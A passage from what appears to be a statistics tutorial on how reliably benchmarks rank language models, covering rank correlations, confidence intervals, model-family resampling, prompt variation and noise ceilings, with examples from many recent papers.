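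The rank correlation between two benchmarks also depends on which models are in the panel. Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a reasoning test, had a rho of about 0.5 across all 4,576 of Sha and Zhao's models but −0.64 in a selected group of 188.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores, which filled 23% of their table of models and benchmarks. They hid some scores and found that two dimensions predicted the hidden ones best. The first was general capability. The second separated models by subject, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) mentions a similar second component, which separates out models strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

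Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a model's scores on just five benchmarks to predict its other scores, with a median error of 3.9 points. This is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one. But the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified had a spread of only 2.3 points, so such predictions would be little help in choosing between them.

A dimension can also be useful even if it is too small to pass a statistical test for keeping it. Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks that require tools, and they correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with each other. Zhu predicted each of the four from the other 11 benchmarks. Three factors gave a smaller error than one with linear methods, which fitted best, but tree-based methods gave the opposite result. The high correlations therefore don't rule out that these benchmarks partly measure a separate ability.

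Models can have several distinct abilities even when one dimension dominates their scores. In a primary school, shoe size and reading skill put the children in a similar order because both increase with age. Model size and release date may play the same role here, since newer and larger models usually improve at many things at once. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size in Kearns's data lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Release date explained about half the variation in Zhu's own main factor.

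### Giving every model the same preparation

Other researchers complain that benchmarks contradict each other, which seems odd if one dimension dominates. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. They found an average Kendall's tau of only 0.52 between the rankings from two benchmarks, and suspected that some models had seen more training material resembling particular tests.

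To remove this advantage, they trained every model on each benchmark's own training questions, then tested it on separate questions. This produced 1,464 trained models. The average tau rose to 0.76, and tau increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The change was most noticeable for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without answer options, whose average tau rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

The extra training might have created the agreement by making the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues ranked base models, which have had no training in following instructions, by how well they predicted ordinary text before the extra training. The average tau between this ranking and the benchmark rankings after the training was 0.78, so most of the agreement probably reflects differences that already existed. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51. How far the results apply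 to the largest models is also uncertain, because their developers often don't let others train them.

These results conflict less with a dominant dimension than they first appear to. Under the normal assumption, a tau of 0.52 corresponds to a rho of about 0.71, not far below Zhu's average of 0.79. The first component already explained 70% of the variance before the extra training, which raised the share to 86%.

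Differences in ability also didn't account for most of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues sorted their benchmarks into six categories, such as mathematics, medicine and question answering. Weighting their published averages by the number of pairs gives a tau of 0.57 within categories and 0.50 between them. After the extra training, the figures are 0.77 and 0.75. Equal preparation made benchmarks agree much more, but those in the same category still agreed only slightly more than those in different categories.

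Mathematics was a partial exception. Before the extra training, the two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of 0.55 with each other, lower than their average of 0.64 with tests of common sense. Afterwards, they had a tau of 0.84 with each other and 0.72 with the common-sense tests. Unequal preparation had apparently hidden that the two benchmarks measure a shared ability, although a single pair of benchmarks is weak evidence.

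Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggest that preparation may also explain part of their second dimension. General capability can therefore produce similar rankings even when tests measure different abilities, and differences in preparation can make rankings diverge between tests of the same ability.

### What to compare rho with

Suppose, for example, that 70% of the variance in models' scores on a mathematics benchmark comes from general capability, 20% from preparation for that benchmark and its format, 5% from mathematical ability in particular, and 5% from noise. If these four parts are independent and noise is never shared between tests, the covariance of two tests' scores is the variance they share.

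The table gives the expected rho between the original and five other tests, for a large panel with normally distributed scores.

| Test compared with the original | Shared variance | Pearson's r | Expected rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded version, same preparation | 95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| History test in the same format, same preparation | 90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| New mathematics questions, no special preparation | 75 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
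| Another mathematics benchmark, separate preparation | 75 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| History benchmark, separate preparation | 70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Each test has a total variance of 100, except the new mathematics questions. Preparation doesn't affect scores on those questions, so their total variance is 80 and r is 75/√(100 × 80), or 0.84.

A cut-off of 0.85 would accept the history test and reject the new mathematics questions, even though only the new questions measure mathematics. The new questions might be the fairer test, since no model has been trained specifically for them.

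The last two rows resemble the rankings before Zhang and colleagues' extra training, with modest agreement whether or not the benchmarks share a subject. If we remove preparation from both benchmarks in each pair, rho rises to 0.93 for the two mathematics benchmarks and 0.86 for mathematics and history, but the subject still makes only a small difference.

So when a benchmark is perturbed, the same panel should also take tests of other abilities, at least some of them in the same format as the original. The original's rho with the perturbed version should be clearly higher than its rho with those tests. In the example, a reworded version with a rho of 0.95 looks far better than the history benchmark at 0.68, but most of that gap comes from preparation. The history test in the same format, at 0.89, is a better comparison.

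Both correlations use the same original scores, so we should estimate the uncertainty in the difference between them directly. One way is to draw many random samples of models and recalculate both correlations for each. Desai and colleagues sample whole model families because related models tend to have similar scores.

Tests of other abilities sometimes agree with the original test almost as well as a repeat of it would. The subjects of MMLU-Pro are probably close to this point, with an average rho of 0.95 between them. In such cases, even a near-perfect rho is little evidence that two tests measure the same ability, and item-level answers or an outside measure of the ability would be more useful.

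## Conclusions drawn from a handful of models

A rank correlation found in a few models can disappear when more are added. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared benchmarks for the safety of AI agents. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides whether each is unsafe. In AgentHarm, the model acts as the agent and scores well by not completing harmful tasks. Across the first seven models, the rank correlation (rho) between the two scores was −0.64, because the models that completed fewer harmful tasks also recognised fewer harmless records as harmless. Wang and colleagues interpreted this as a trade-off, but withdrew the claim after rho came out at +0.02 across 18 models.

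A quarter of the random seven-model sets drawn from the 18 models had a rho of at least 0.5, positive or negative. That is close to the share expected by chance. If two rankings of seven models are unrelated, all 5,040 possible orders are equally likely, and 27% of them give a rho at least that far from zero. 14% give a rho of at least 0.64, positive or negative.

The problem was having only seven models. Longer tests would not have helped much, because when Wang and colleagues resampled the items in each benchmark, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at an average rho of at least 0.97.

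A second correlation in the same audit also shrank, and chance is a less convincing explanation for it. The share of harmless records a model recognised correlated with its MMLU score at a rho of 0.85 across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20. Two unrelated rankings of nine models would produce a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, less than 1% of the time. But the audit compared many pairs of scores, and the largest of many correlations is more likely to be a fluke than one chosen in advance. The first nine models also weren't chosen at random, so they may have differed from the later ones.

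### Counting the possible orders

With four models, rho can take only 11 values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Chanin (2026) faced this limit in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of scores for sparse autoencoders, which are tools for splitting a language model's internal activity into interpretable features. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random seeds and checked whether each of 34 metrics ranked the variants the same way for every seed.

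Four model variants can be ordered in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings have a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly. If 34 metrics ranked the variants at random, we would expect one or two to give the same ranking on any two seeds. Agreement across all three seeds is better evidence, since it has a 1 in 576 chance of happening at random. Four of Chanin's metrics ranked the variants identically across all three seeds, but they are closely related and shouldn't count as four separate successes.

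Several metrics had a negative average rho between seeds. Chanin calculated that random rankings would give a negative average 55% of the time, and so did not interpret these values as real disagreement.

The table gives the exact probabilities for unrelated rankings without ties.

| Models | Same order | rho of 0.9 or more | rho of 0.8 or more | rho at least 0.5 from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
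| 4 | 1 in 24 | 4.2% | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 1 in 120 | 4.2% | 6.7% | 45.0% |
| 6 | 1 in 720 | 0.8% | 2.9% | 29.7% |
| 7 | 1 in 5,040 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 26.7% |

With five models, a random ranking would match or exceed the rho of 0.90 from the example worked by hand in 5 of the 120 possible orders. Those five are the perfect match and the four orders that differ from it by swapping one pair of neighbours.

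Statistical software often approximates the p-value of a rank correlation instead of counting the possible orders. For five models and a rho of 0.9, the usual approximation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.037, while the exact value is 10/120, or 0.083. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting by language models, therefore uses exact probabilities for groups of ten models or fewer. It also notes that the two-sided value can't fall below 2/n!, where n! is the number of possible orders of n models. For four models that minimum is 0.083, so even a perfect match can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

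The approximation is most clearly wrong when two rankings match perfectly. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compares two rankings of eight neural-network designs, and both rho and tau are exactly 1. The paper reports a p-value of about 0 for rho and 0.0000496 for tau. The correct p-value for both is 2/8!, or 0.0000496.

### Intervals for rho and for the spread

A confidence interval is more useful than a p-value here, because it shows which other values of rho are compatible with the data. The usual method first stretches the scale near −1 and 1:

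z = ½ ln((1 + rho)/(1 − rho))

On this scale, known as Fisher's z, the standard error is approximately

SE = √((1 + rho²/2)/(n − 3))

The 95% interval runs from z − 1.96 × SE to z + 1.96 × SE, and (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) converts each limit back to a correlation. For a rho of 0.9 with ten models, z is 1.47 and SE is 0.45, so the limits are 0.59 and 2.35 on the z scale, or 0.53 and 0.98 as correlations.

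With five models, the same rho has an interval from −0.17 to above 0.99. The approximation behind this interval is poor with so few models, partly because five models can produce only 21 different values of rho, but even a better formula couldn't give a precise estimate from five models.

For the two safety benchmarks, the formula gives an interval of −0.95 to 0.31 with the original seven models and −0.45 to 0.48 with all 18. The results from all 18 models no longer give a reason to believe in a trade-off, but the two scores could still be related.

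Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) were rightly cautious about a result from ten models in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. They tested the models on standard clinical cases and on real laboratory reports, and the two rankings had a rho of 0.19. One medical system, OpenEvidence, came seventh on the cases and first on the reports. The interval for rho ran from −0.51 to 0.73, and rather than conclude that the two levels of testing measure different abilities, they wrote that ten models were too few to determine how well the levels agree.

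The estimated spread is about as uncertain. If models' scores are normally distributed, (n − 1) times the squared estimate divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives a confidence interval for the true spread. Chanin uses this result for five repeated runs of one metric, and the arithmetic is the same for five models. The 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the original spread of 12.6 points in the worked example has an interval from 7.6 to 36 points.

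| Models | 95% interval for an observed rho of 0.9 | True spread as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 to above 0.99 | 0.60 to 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.69 to 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.72 to 0.97 | 0.76 to 1.46 |
| 50 | 0.81 to 0.95 | 0.84 to 1.25 |

These intervals are calculated as if the panel were a random sample from a larger population of models, so they matter to anyone who wants to know how other models, including future ones, would perform on the perturbed benchmark. For someone choosing only among the five models tested, those five are the whole population, and the only remaining uncertainty is the noise within each score.

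### Testing a change in spread

Comparing the spreads on two versions of a benchmark by checking whether their separate intervals overlap is a mistake, because both versions test the same models. If the panel happens to include one very weak model, the spread will be large on both versions, and much of that effect cancels out in the ratio of the two spreads. The ordinary F-test for two variances also ignores this pairing. Yee (1987), in *Comparative precision of laboratory methods*, warns that the F-test can therefore miss a real difference when two laboratory methods measure the same samples, and recommends a test that Pitman published in 1939.

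The Pitman-Morgan test, as it is now known, starts from each model's sum and difference, x + y and x − y. Multiplying out the covariance of these two quantities gives

cov(x + y, x − y) = var(x) − var(y)

because the two terms in cov(x, y) cancel. *Evidence of batch effects masking treatment effect in GAW20 methylation data*, a genetics study that compared the same people before and after treatment, explains the test this way. The variances are equal exactly when the sums and differences are uncorrelated, so an ordinary test for zero correlation will do.

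In the worked example, the sums are 152, 140, 121, 115 and 90, and the differences are 12, 8, 11, 1 and 10. Their correlation is 0.24, which gives a p-value of 0.70. There is no sign that the spread has changed, but a test on only five models would be unlikely to detect a change.

The test also works from published summaries. If q is the spread ratio and r is Pearson's correlation between the two sets of scores, then

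t = (q² − 1) × √(n − 2) / (2q × √(1 − r²))

which we compare with a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. A high r makes the denominator small, so the test detects smaller changes when the versions agree closely. Solving for all the ratios that the test would not reject gives a 95% interval. For the example it runs from 0.50 to 1.68, while an interval that ignored the pairing would run from 0.30 to 2.85.

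For the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, the spread of scores grew by a factor of 1.36 under stricter grading, and r was 0.78. The formula gives a t of 2.6 and a p-value of about 0.01. The ordinary F-test gives a p-value of about 0.10, so someone relying on it might have dismissed the change as chance.

The p-value depends on the scores being roughly normal, and one outlying model can break that assumption. The genetics study repeated its analysis with rank-based tests as a check, and the equivalent here is to calculate Spearman's rho between the sums and the differences. *Comparison of two dependent within subject coefficients of variation* describes a related test by Bradley and Blackwood that checks the means and the variances together. It is less useful for a repaired benchmark, because a uniform rise in scores would produce a significant result even if the gaps between models hadn't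 changed.

### Better than chance is too low a bar

Most p-values reported with rho test whether the true correlation is zero. That made sense for the two safety benchmarks, which might have been unrelated, but it is the wrong test for two versions of one benchmark. Nobody expects a reworded mathematics test to rank models at random, and even tests of different subjects usually have high correlations.

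With ten models, a rho of 0.65 is just significant at the 5% level. But the squared rank differences then add up to about 58, so a typical model has moved more than two places out of ten. A ranking that changes this much is not stable, however small the p-value. It is also a mistake to call a benchmark unstable just because the correlation is not significant. With five models, even a rho of 0.9 is not significant by the exact two-sided test, though the benchmark may be perfectly stable.

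To claim stability, we should choose the lowest acceptable rho in advance and check that the whole interval lies above it. If the minimum is 0.8, then by the formula above we need at least 42 models when the observed rho is 0.9, and at least 14 when it is 0.95.

The minimum acceptable correlation should come from the noise ceiling if it has been measured. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, suggest another standard for new benchmarks. They compare a new benchmark's correlation with a chosen reference to the correlations that many existing benchmarks have with that reference. This standard is still lenient for a perturbed benchmark, which should agree with its original more closely than separately built benchmarks do.

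Test designers have the same problem when they need two interchangeable forms of an exam. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* requires the forms to have equivalent means and variances, and checks the means using two one-sided tests. The designer picks the largest difference that would be harmless, say two points, and then tests separately whether the true difference is below +2 and above −2. The forms pass only if both tests succeed. This is harder with a small sample, whereas an ordinary test for a difference is more likely to find none when the sample is small. By the same reasoning, an interval of 0.50 to 1.68 for the spread is no basis for saying that it stayed the same.

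### Leaving models out and resampling them

An easy check is to drop each model in turn and recalculate rho. If rho changes a lot when one model is dropped, the conclusion depends on that model. In the five-model example, dropping either C or D raises rho from 0.90 to 1, because the two rankings differ only in the order of C and D.

The range of correlations obtained by leaving out one model at a time is not a confidence interval, though some papers report it as one. *FLARE* (2026) proposes a method for ranking text-embedding models without labelled data and compares the method's ranking of eight models with a supervised ranking on 11 datasets. It reports the lowest and highest leave-one-out rho as a "non-parametric confidence interval", which on one dataset ran from 0.143 to 0.607. For a rho of 0.4 with eight models, Fisher's formula gives a much wider 95% confidence interval, from −0.45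 to 0.87. The paper's narrower conclusion, that no single model was responsible for the positive correlations, is sound.

Leave-one-out values are close together because they come from nearly the same data. Any two of the eight panels share six of their seven models. For a simple average of eight numbers, the leave-one-out range is typically about a quarter as wide as a 95% interval.

A bootstrap approximates drawing a new panel of models. It picks n models from the original n with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates rho for each of several thousand samples. The interval usually covers the middle 95% of the results. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) used this method to compare shortened search benchmarks with the originals on 18 to 24 models. The lowest of its three intervals ran from 0.882 to 0.997, which is good evidence that the short versions rank models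 much as the long ones do.

The bootstrap is unreliable with five models because an average resample contains only 3.4 different ones. In the worked example, 58% of resamples are missing C or D, and their rho is exactly 1, so most resamples have a higher rho than the original panel. The resulting interval is 0.11 to 1. If the original rho is 1, every resample with at least two different models also gives 1, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty.

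*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* reports a rho of 1 across eight designs, with a bootstrap interval of 0.929 to 1. The bootstrap resampled the training runs within each design but kept the eight designs fixed. The interval therefore shows how much the ranking of these designs might change if training were repeated, not how well the two tuning methods would agree about other designs.

In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) also resampled something other than models. Language models forecast how changes such as adding an AI voice agent would affect simulated bank call centres. Siddiqui and Perera ranked 12 models by these forecasts, then again by forecasts of 33 real changes at organisations. The rho between the two rankings was 0.92, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.92.

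That interval comes from resampling the real changes while holding the 12 models and their benchmark ranking fixed. Its upper limit equals the estimate because the rankings already agreed so closely that a different mix of changes could hardly increase the agreement. Fisher's formula, which treats the models as the random sample, gives 0.67 to 0.98. Each interval covers only one kind of uncertainty, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than either one shows.

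Dropping any one model left rho at 0.90 or above, but dropping the two real changes from a US bank lowered it to 0.73. The result depended more on the choice of real changes than on any single model. Siddiqui and Perera also report a p-value of 0.0002 against chance agreement, but a separate test of whether the models' real-change scores differed at all gave a p-value of 0.07. Five models in the middle of the real-change ranking had nearly equal scores.

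Siddiqui and Perera fixed their criteria before running the benchmark, which is good practice, but the criteria were easy to meet. Rho had to be at least 0.6, the lower limit only had to be above zero, and rho could fall as low as 0.4 when they dropped a model or a source.

### Models from the same family

Fisher's formula and the ordinary bootstrap both assume that each model is an independent draw, but related models tend to score alike. Suppose a panel contains five unrelated models, each in three nearly identical versions. For a rho of 0.9, Fisher's formula with n = 15 gives an interval of 0.66 to 0.97. But the panel holds little more information than five models would, and with n = 5 the interval starts below zero.

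In the comparison of R-Judge and AgentHarm, leaving out all of one developer's models changed rho much more than leaving out a single model. Recalculating rho from the published scores of the 18 models shows that dropping Llama-3.1-8B alone raises it from 0.02 to about 0.20. Wang and colleagues report that removing one developer at a time gives values from −0.22, without OpenAI's six models, to 0.39, without Meta's three.

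The bootstrap can resample developers instead of single models, much as Desai and colleagues resampled model families. Wang and colleagues did this for the correlation between AgentHarm and a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. After adjusting for general knowledge, rho was 0.72 on 19 models, and resampling their eight developers gave an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Treating the models as independent would have given an interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9.

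Eight developers may be too few for this interval to be reliable. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), a study of models that predict individual annotators' labels, resamples its 16 families of datasets. It has only six families of algorithms, and a bootstrap over six groups is unreliable, so it leaves out one algorithm family at a time instead. As described above, this shows which family matters most but doesn't give an interval.

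More test items don't solve the problem either. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found the same for scaffolds, the software that agents use. One of their collections had nine benchmarks, each with only two or three scaffolds. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, because some models do better with one scaffold than another.

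### Choosing the panel

The 2024 study by Perlitz and colleagues used results collected up to January of that year, so its models are long out of date, but its findings about panels of models don't depend on those particular ones. The study compared Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, with MT-Bench, where a language model grades the answers. Kendall's tau between the two ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models the comparison included, so a benchmark's makers could honestly have reported either figure.

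Benchmarks agreed less on the order of models next to each other in the ranking than on the order of randomly chosen models, as range restriction predicts. The difference was larger in smaller panels of models. The top three models were almost never in the same order on different benchmarks.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend at least ten models, chosen at random from a wide range of sizes and designs. By Fisher's formula, ten models are enough to distinguish a rho of 0.9 from zero but not from 0.6, so ten is the bare minimum for a claim of stability. Random choice prevents people from picking models that give a favourable result, but including a wide range of models raises the correlation. They therefore also recommend reporting agreement within groups of 5, 10 or 20 neighbouring models, averaged over several groups where there are enough models.

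## Conclusions drawn from a few seeds or prompts

Even with a large panel, rho and the spread ratio can mislead if each model's score comes from a single run. Suppose we test the same models twice on exactly the same benchmark. Each observed score is the model's true score plus noise. If the noise is unrelated to the true scores, the variances add:

observed variance = true variance + noise variance

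Noise therefore makes the models look further apart than they are. It adds nothing to the covariance between the two runs if it is independent from run to run, so the expected correlation is

r = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

which is the reliability of one run. This is a special case of the earlier rule for how noise lowers a correlation, which Charles Spearman published in 1904.

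The table shows what to expect from running an unchanged benchmark twice on a large panel of models with normally distributed scores, when each score has 2 points of noise.

| True spread (points) | Observed spread (points) | Expected r | Expected rho | Pairs that swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 26% |
| 12 | 12.2 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 7% |

If the models are similar, a rho of 0.68 may therefore reflect only noise in the scores. Averaging four runs of each version would cut the noise from 2 points to 1 and raise the expected r from 0.69 to 0.90.

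The spread can also appear to change because the two sets of scores average different numbers of runs. Suppose the original scores are averages of ten runs, the new scores come from one, and the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the true spread is 3 points both times, the observed spreads would be about 3.1 and 3.6, a ratio of 1.18. Subtracting the noise variance corrects this, since √(3.6² − 2²) is 3.0. We should estimate that variance after removing any shift that affects all the models equally, because such a shift doesn't widen the spread.

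The correction needs a good estimate of the noise. With three runs of one model, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. If the models are equally noisy, pooling three runs from each of ten models narrows this to between 0.77 and 1.44 times the estimate. If the noise estimate is larger than the observed spread, the data show no clear differences between the models, and a spread ratio has little meaning.

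### Noise that more runs can't remove

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, the random variation in a model's answers to the same questions, from data noise, the variation due to which questions happened to be sampled. Rerunning the test on the same questions reduces only prediction noise.

The model in the earlier example is always right on 60% of questions, always wrong on 20% and right half the time on the rest. On a random set of 100 questions, its prediction noise has a standard deviation of 2.2 points and its data noise 4.0, for a combined standard deviation of 4.6. Averaging ten runs would cut the prediction noise to 0.7 points, but the combined figure would still be 4.1.

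Data noise matters more when a benchmark is rebuilt with new questions than when its existing questions are reworded. A model that was lucky with the original questions will probably be lucky again if they are only reworded, but that luck won't carry over to new questions.

| Source of noise | Do more runs reduce it? | Does a reworded version share it? | Does a rebuilt version share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
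| Choice of questions | No | Yes | No |
| Randomness in the answers | Yes | No | No |
| Instructions and prompt format | Only if the runs vary them | Yes, if both use the same prompts | Yes, if both use the same prompts |
| Training seed | No, only new training runs do | Yes | Yes |

Training seeds matter mainly to developers comparing ways of training a model. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) measured the variation across eight seeds of a 410-million-parameter model. The variation was largest on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge and smallest on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and MathQA. Accuracy explains part of this, since a pass-or-fail result varies most when a model has an even chance of passing. After a correction for accuracy, the variation on HellaSwag was still about twice the minimum expected from chance. The paper attributes the excess to wrong options to which the model assigns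 almost as much probability as the right one, so a small difference between training runs changes which option it picks.

Retraining a large model just to measure this noise is usually too expensive, so Heineman and colleagues used checkpoints from the end of one training run instead. Someone choosing between released models can ignore training seeds, because each model comes from one particular run.

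Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero makes repeat runs agree more closely but doesn't necessarily make the scores more accurate. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) describes a true-or-false example by Miller in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the variance of the estimate from 1/12 to 1/4 and moved the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. A near-perfect correlation between two runs at temperature zero is therefore a poor guide to how stable the ranking would be under other conditions.

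The same review cites an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. If all the noise had come from randomness in the answers, 20 repeats would have raised it to about 0.91, so most of the noise must have come from something that stayed the same in every repeat.

### Sixteen prompts for each model

Prompts are one such source. Li and Ni found 16 reversals among 270 comparisons on four benchmarks, including the one between Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2-1.5B on ARC-Easy. They used 16 prompts, which combined four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options.

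The analysis averages over wording and option order because papers rarely report them with their scores, and any reasonable choice could replace another. It keeps results without solved examples separate from results with two, because papers report "zero-shot" and "two-shot" accuracy separately. Averaging the two settings together would put Qwen2-1.5B 6.4 points ahead on ARC-Easy and hide that it trails without examples. Across the four benchmarks, such averaging gave a single winner for 15 of the 16 reversals.

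Fifteen of the 16 reversals involve Llama-3.2-3B, so they are closer to one finding about that model than to 15 separate findings about benchmarks. In the other reversal, Qwen2.5-0.5B leads Qwen2-0.5B by 6.1 points without examples and trails it by 6.9 points with two examples.

Most other results were stable once Li and Ni averaged over the 16 prompts. On ARC-Easy, 93 of the 105 pairs of models had the same clear winner with and without examples. With four new wordings that Li and Ni wrote, only one of the 93 results reversed. Five of the 93 reversed on at least one of the original prompts, so a study with a single prompt could have got those pairs wrong.

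They also compared each model with itself, scoring it once on half of its prompts and once on the other half, so any winner in this test is false. The method that averaged over the number of examples found a winner in 18.7% of cases, and the method that kept each number of examples separate found one in 3.6%. Adding more questions would not help, because it would only measure the difference between the two sets of prompts more precisely. An original and a perturbed benchmark should therefore use the same prompts unless the prompts are what is being changed.

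In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) varied more settings at once. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias, toxicity and excessive refusal. On four of them, they used 48 combinations of prompt, temperature, number of examples and scoring method. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared. Every combination used the same questions, and scores with random sampling were already averaged over five seeds.

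This result is less serious than it sounds, because an order counts even if it appears in only one of the 48 combinations. Some combinations also measured different things, since one scoring method used the answer a model wrote and the other compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. But the result shows that using five seeds gives little protection if someone can choose the other settings after seeing the scores.

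### Why the textbook correction can fail

Spearman's rule suggests correcting for noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For the panel with a true spread of 3 points, 0.69/√(0.69 × 0.69) gives the correct value, 1. In practice we have to estimate the reliabilities, and the correction becomes erratic when an estimate is close to zero. An observed correlation of 0.3 with estimated reliabilities of 0.04 and 0.09 gives a corrected value of 5, although a correlation cannot exceed 1.

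An estimated reliability can even be negative. Li and Ni estimate the reliability of an average over several runs as

1 − (variation within units / variation between units)

where a unit is whatever is being measured, such as a model or a question. Both kinds of variation are on a scale that makes them equal, on average, when the units don't really differ. By chance, the variation within units can then come out larger.

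Li and Ni measured how difficult each training picture is in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They used the size of the model's error early in training and how much its confidence in the right answer fluctuates, and correlated these two measures across the roughly 500 pictures in each class. With only two training seeds, some estimated reliabilities were as low as −0.06. The textbook correction for unreliability gave correlations beyond 1 or −1 in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

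Estimating the reliabilities from separate seeds doesn't solve the problem. Li and Ni prove that, under fairly general conditions, the correction still has an infinite expected squared error, because reliability estimates just above zero produce enormous corrected values.

One proposed rule corrects a correlation for unreliability only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divides by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. In simulations with reliabilities of 0.2 and a true correlation of 0.4, the rule made no correction in 94% of cases with 20 units and in 12% with 500. With 500 units, it reduced the squared error from 0.105 to 0.048.

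The units in a benchmark comparison are models, and a panel rarely has 500 of them. It helps that reliability is usually well above 0.2, but small panels can still give badly wrong estimates. With five models, two runs each and a true single-run reliability of 0.69, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less about 6% of the time.

The textbook correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. On CIFAR-100, errors in the two difficulty measures had a correlation of 0.28 when both came from the same training run. Li and Ni avoided this by taking each measure from a different seed. Their rule then raised the correlation between the measures from 0.64 to 0.88 across all 50,000 images, a far more believable result than those for single classes.

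### Measuring the noise ceiling

A safer approach is to estimate the noise ceiling directly by running the original benchmark again with the same panel and calculating rho between the two runs. If the two original runs have a rho of 0.70 and the perturbed version has a rho of 0.68 with the original, there is no sign that the benchmark has changed. If the two original runs have a rho of 0.97, a rho of 0.68 for the perturbed version is good evidence of a change, provided the panel is large enough for the difference to be clear.

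We should also run the perturbed version twice, because it may be noisier than the original. If two runs of the original correlate at 0.95 and two runs of the perturbed version at 0.80, the highest correlation we can expect between the versions is √(0.95 × 0.80), or 0.87. For a rebuilt benchmark, the repeat run should also use different questions. For example, we could split the original into halves and compare them.

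In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They had a language model paraphrase, lengthen, shorten or translate the texts in existing benchmarks, and did this three times with different seeds. The table shows the average Kendall's tau for 11 models on 19 English datasets and 9 models on 13 multilingual ones.

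| Changed texts | Between repeat runs | With the original |
|---|---|---|
| English, all changes | 0.907 | 0.555 |
| English, paraphrased | 0.951 | 0.706 |
| English, translated and back | 0.890 | 0.802 |
| English, translated | 0.782 | 0.386 |
| Multilingual, all changes | 0.941 | 0.761 |

The repeat runs agree much better with each other than with the original, so randomness in the rewriting explains little of the reordering. Frank and Afli averaged the three runs before comparing them with the original, so the true ceiling is probably higher than the table suggests. For English, it would be roughly 0.96 under the normal assumption and with no such randomness in the original scores.

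Noise can't explain the change in spread either. The published average scores on English have a spread of 3.3 points on the original texts and 5.1 on the changed ones. All-MiniLM-L12-v2, one of the noisier models, had an average run-to-run standard deviation of about 1.5 points on single datasets. Removing that much noise from the 5.1-point spread, by subtracting the variances, leaves 4.9 points.

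Translation accounts for most of the increase in spread. The spread was 11.9 points on translated texts, whereas paraphrases and similar changes reduced it to 3.0. The English-only All-MiniLM-L12-v2 lost 29 points on translated texts, while the multilingual Qwen3-Embedding-8B lost 6. The translated benchmark therefore measures a second ability, which may be irrelevant to someone who needs a model only for English.

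Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, used more seeds on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark for models that forecast time series such as electricity use. To create new test data, they strengthened patterns in the original series, such as trends, by random amounts. With ten seeds, the average rho between the resulting rankings was 0.987 for short forecasts, and the rankings for medium and long forecasts did not change.

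This stability arises because the scores vary much less between seeds than between models. On short forecasts, the average errors of the seven main models ranged from 1.29 to 1.41, with a spread of 0.053. Across seeds, each model's average had a standard deviation of only 0.004 to 0.006, about a tenth of that spread. One refresh is probably enough to separate most of these models, but TimesFM 3.0 and Toto 2.0 both averaged 1.29 and could easily swap places.

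All ten refreshes started from the same original series, so comparing them doesn't capture the noise from choosing those series. It also measures only how well the refreshed versions agree with each other. Their rho with the original leaderboard could be much lower than the 0.987 between refreshes, as the embedding results illustrate.

### Fewer questions and a larger spread

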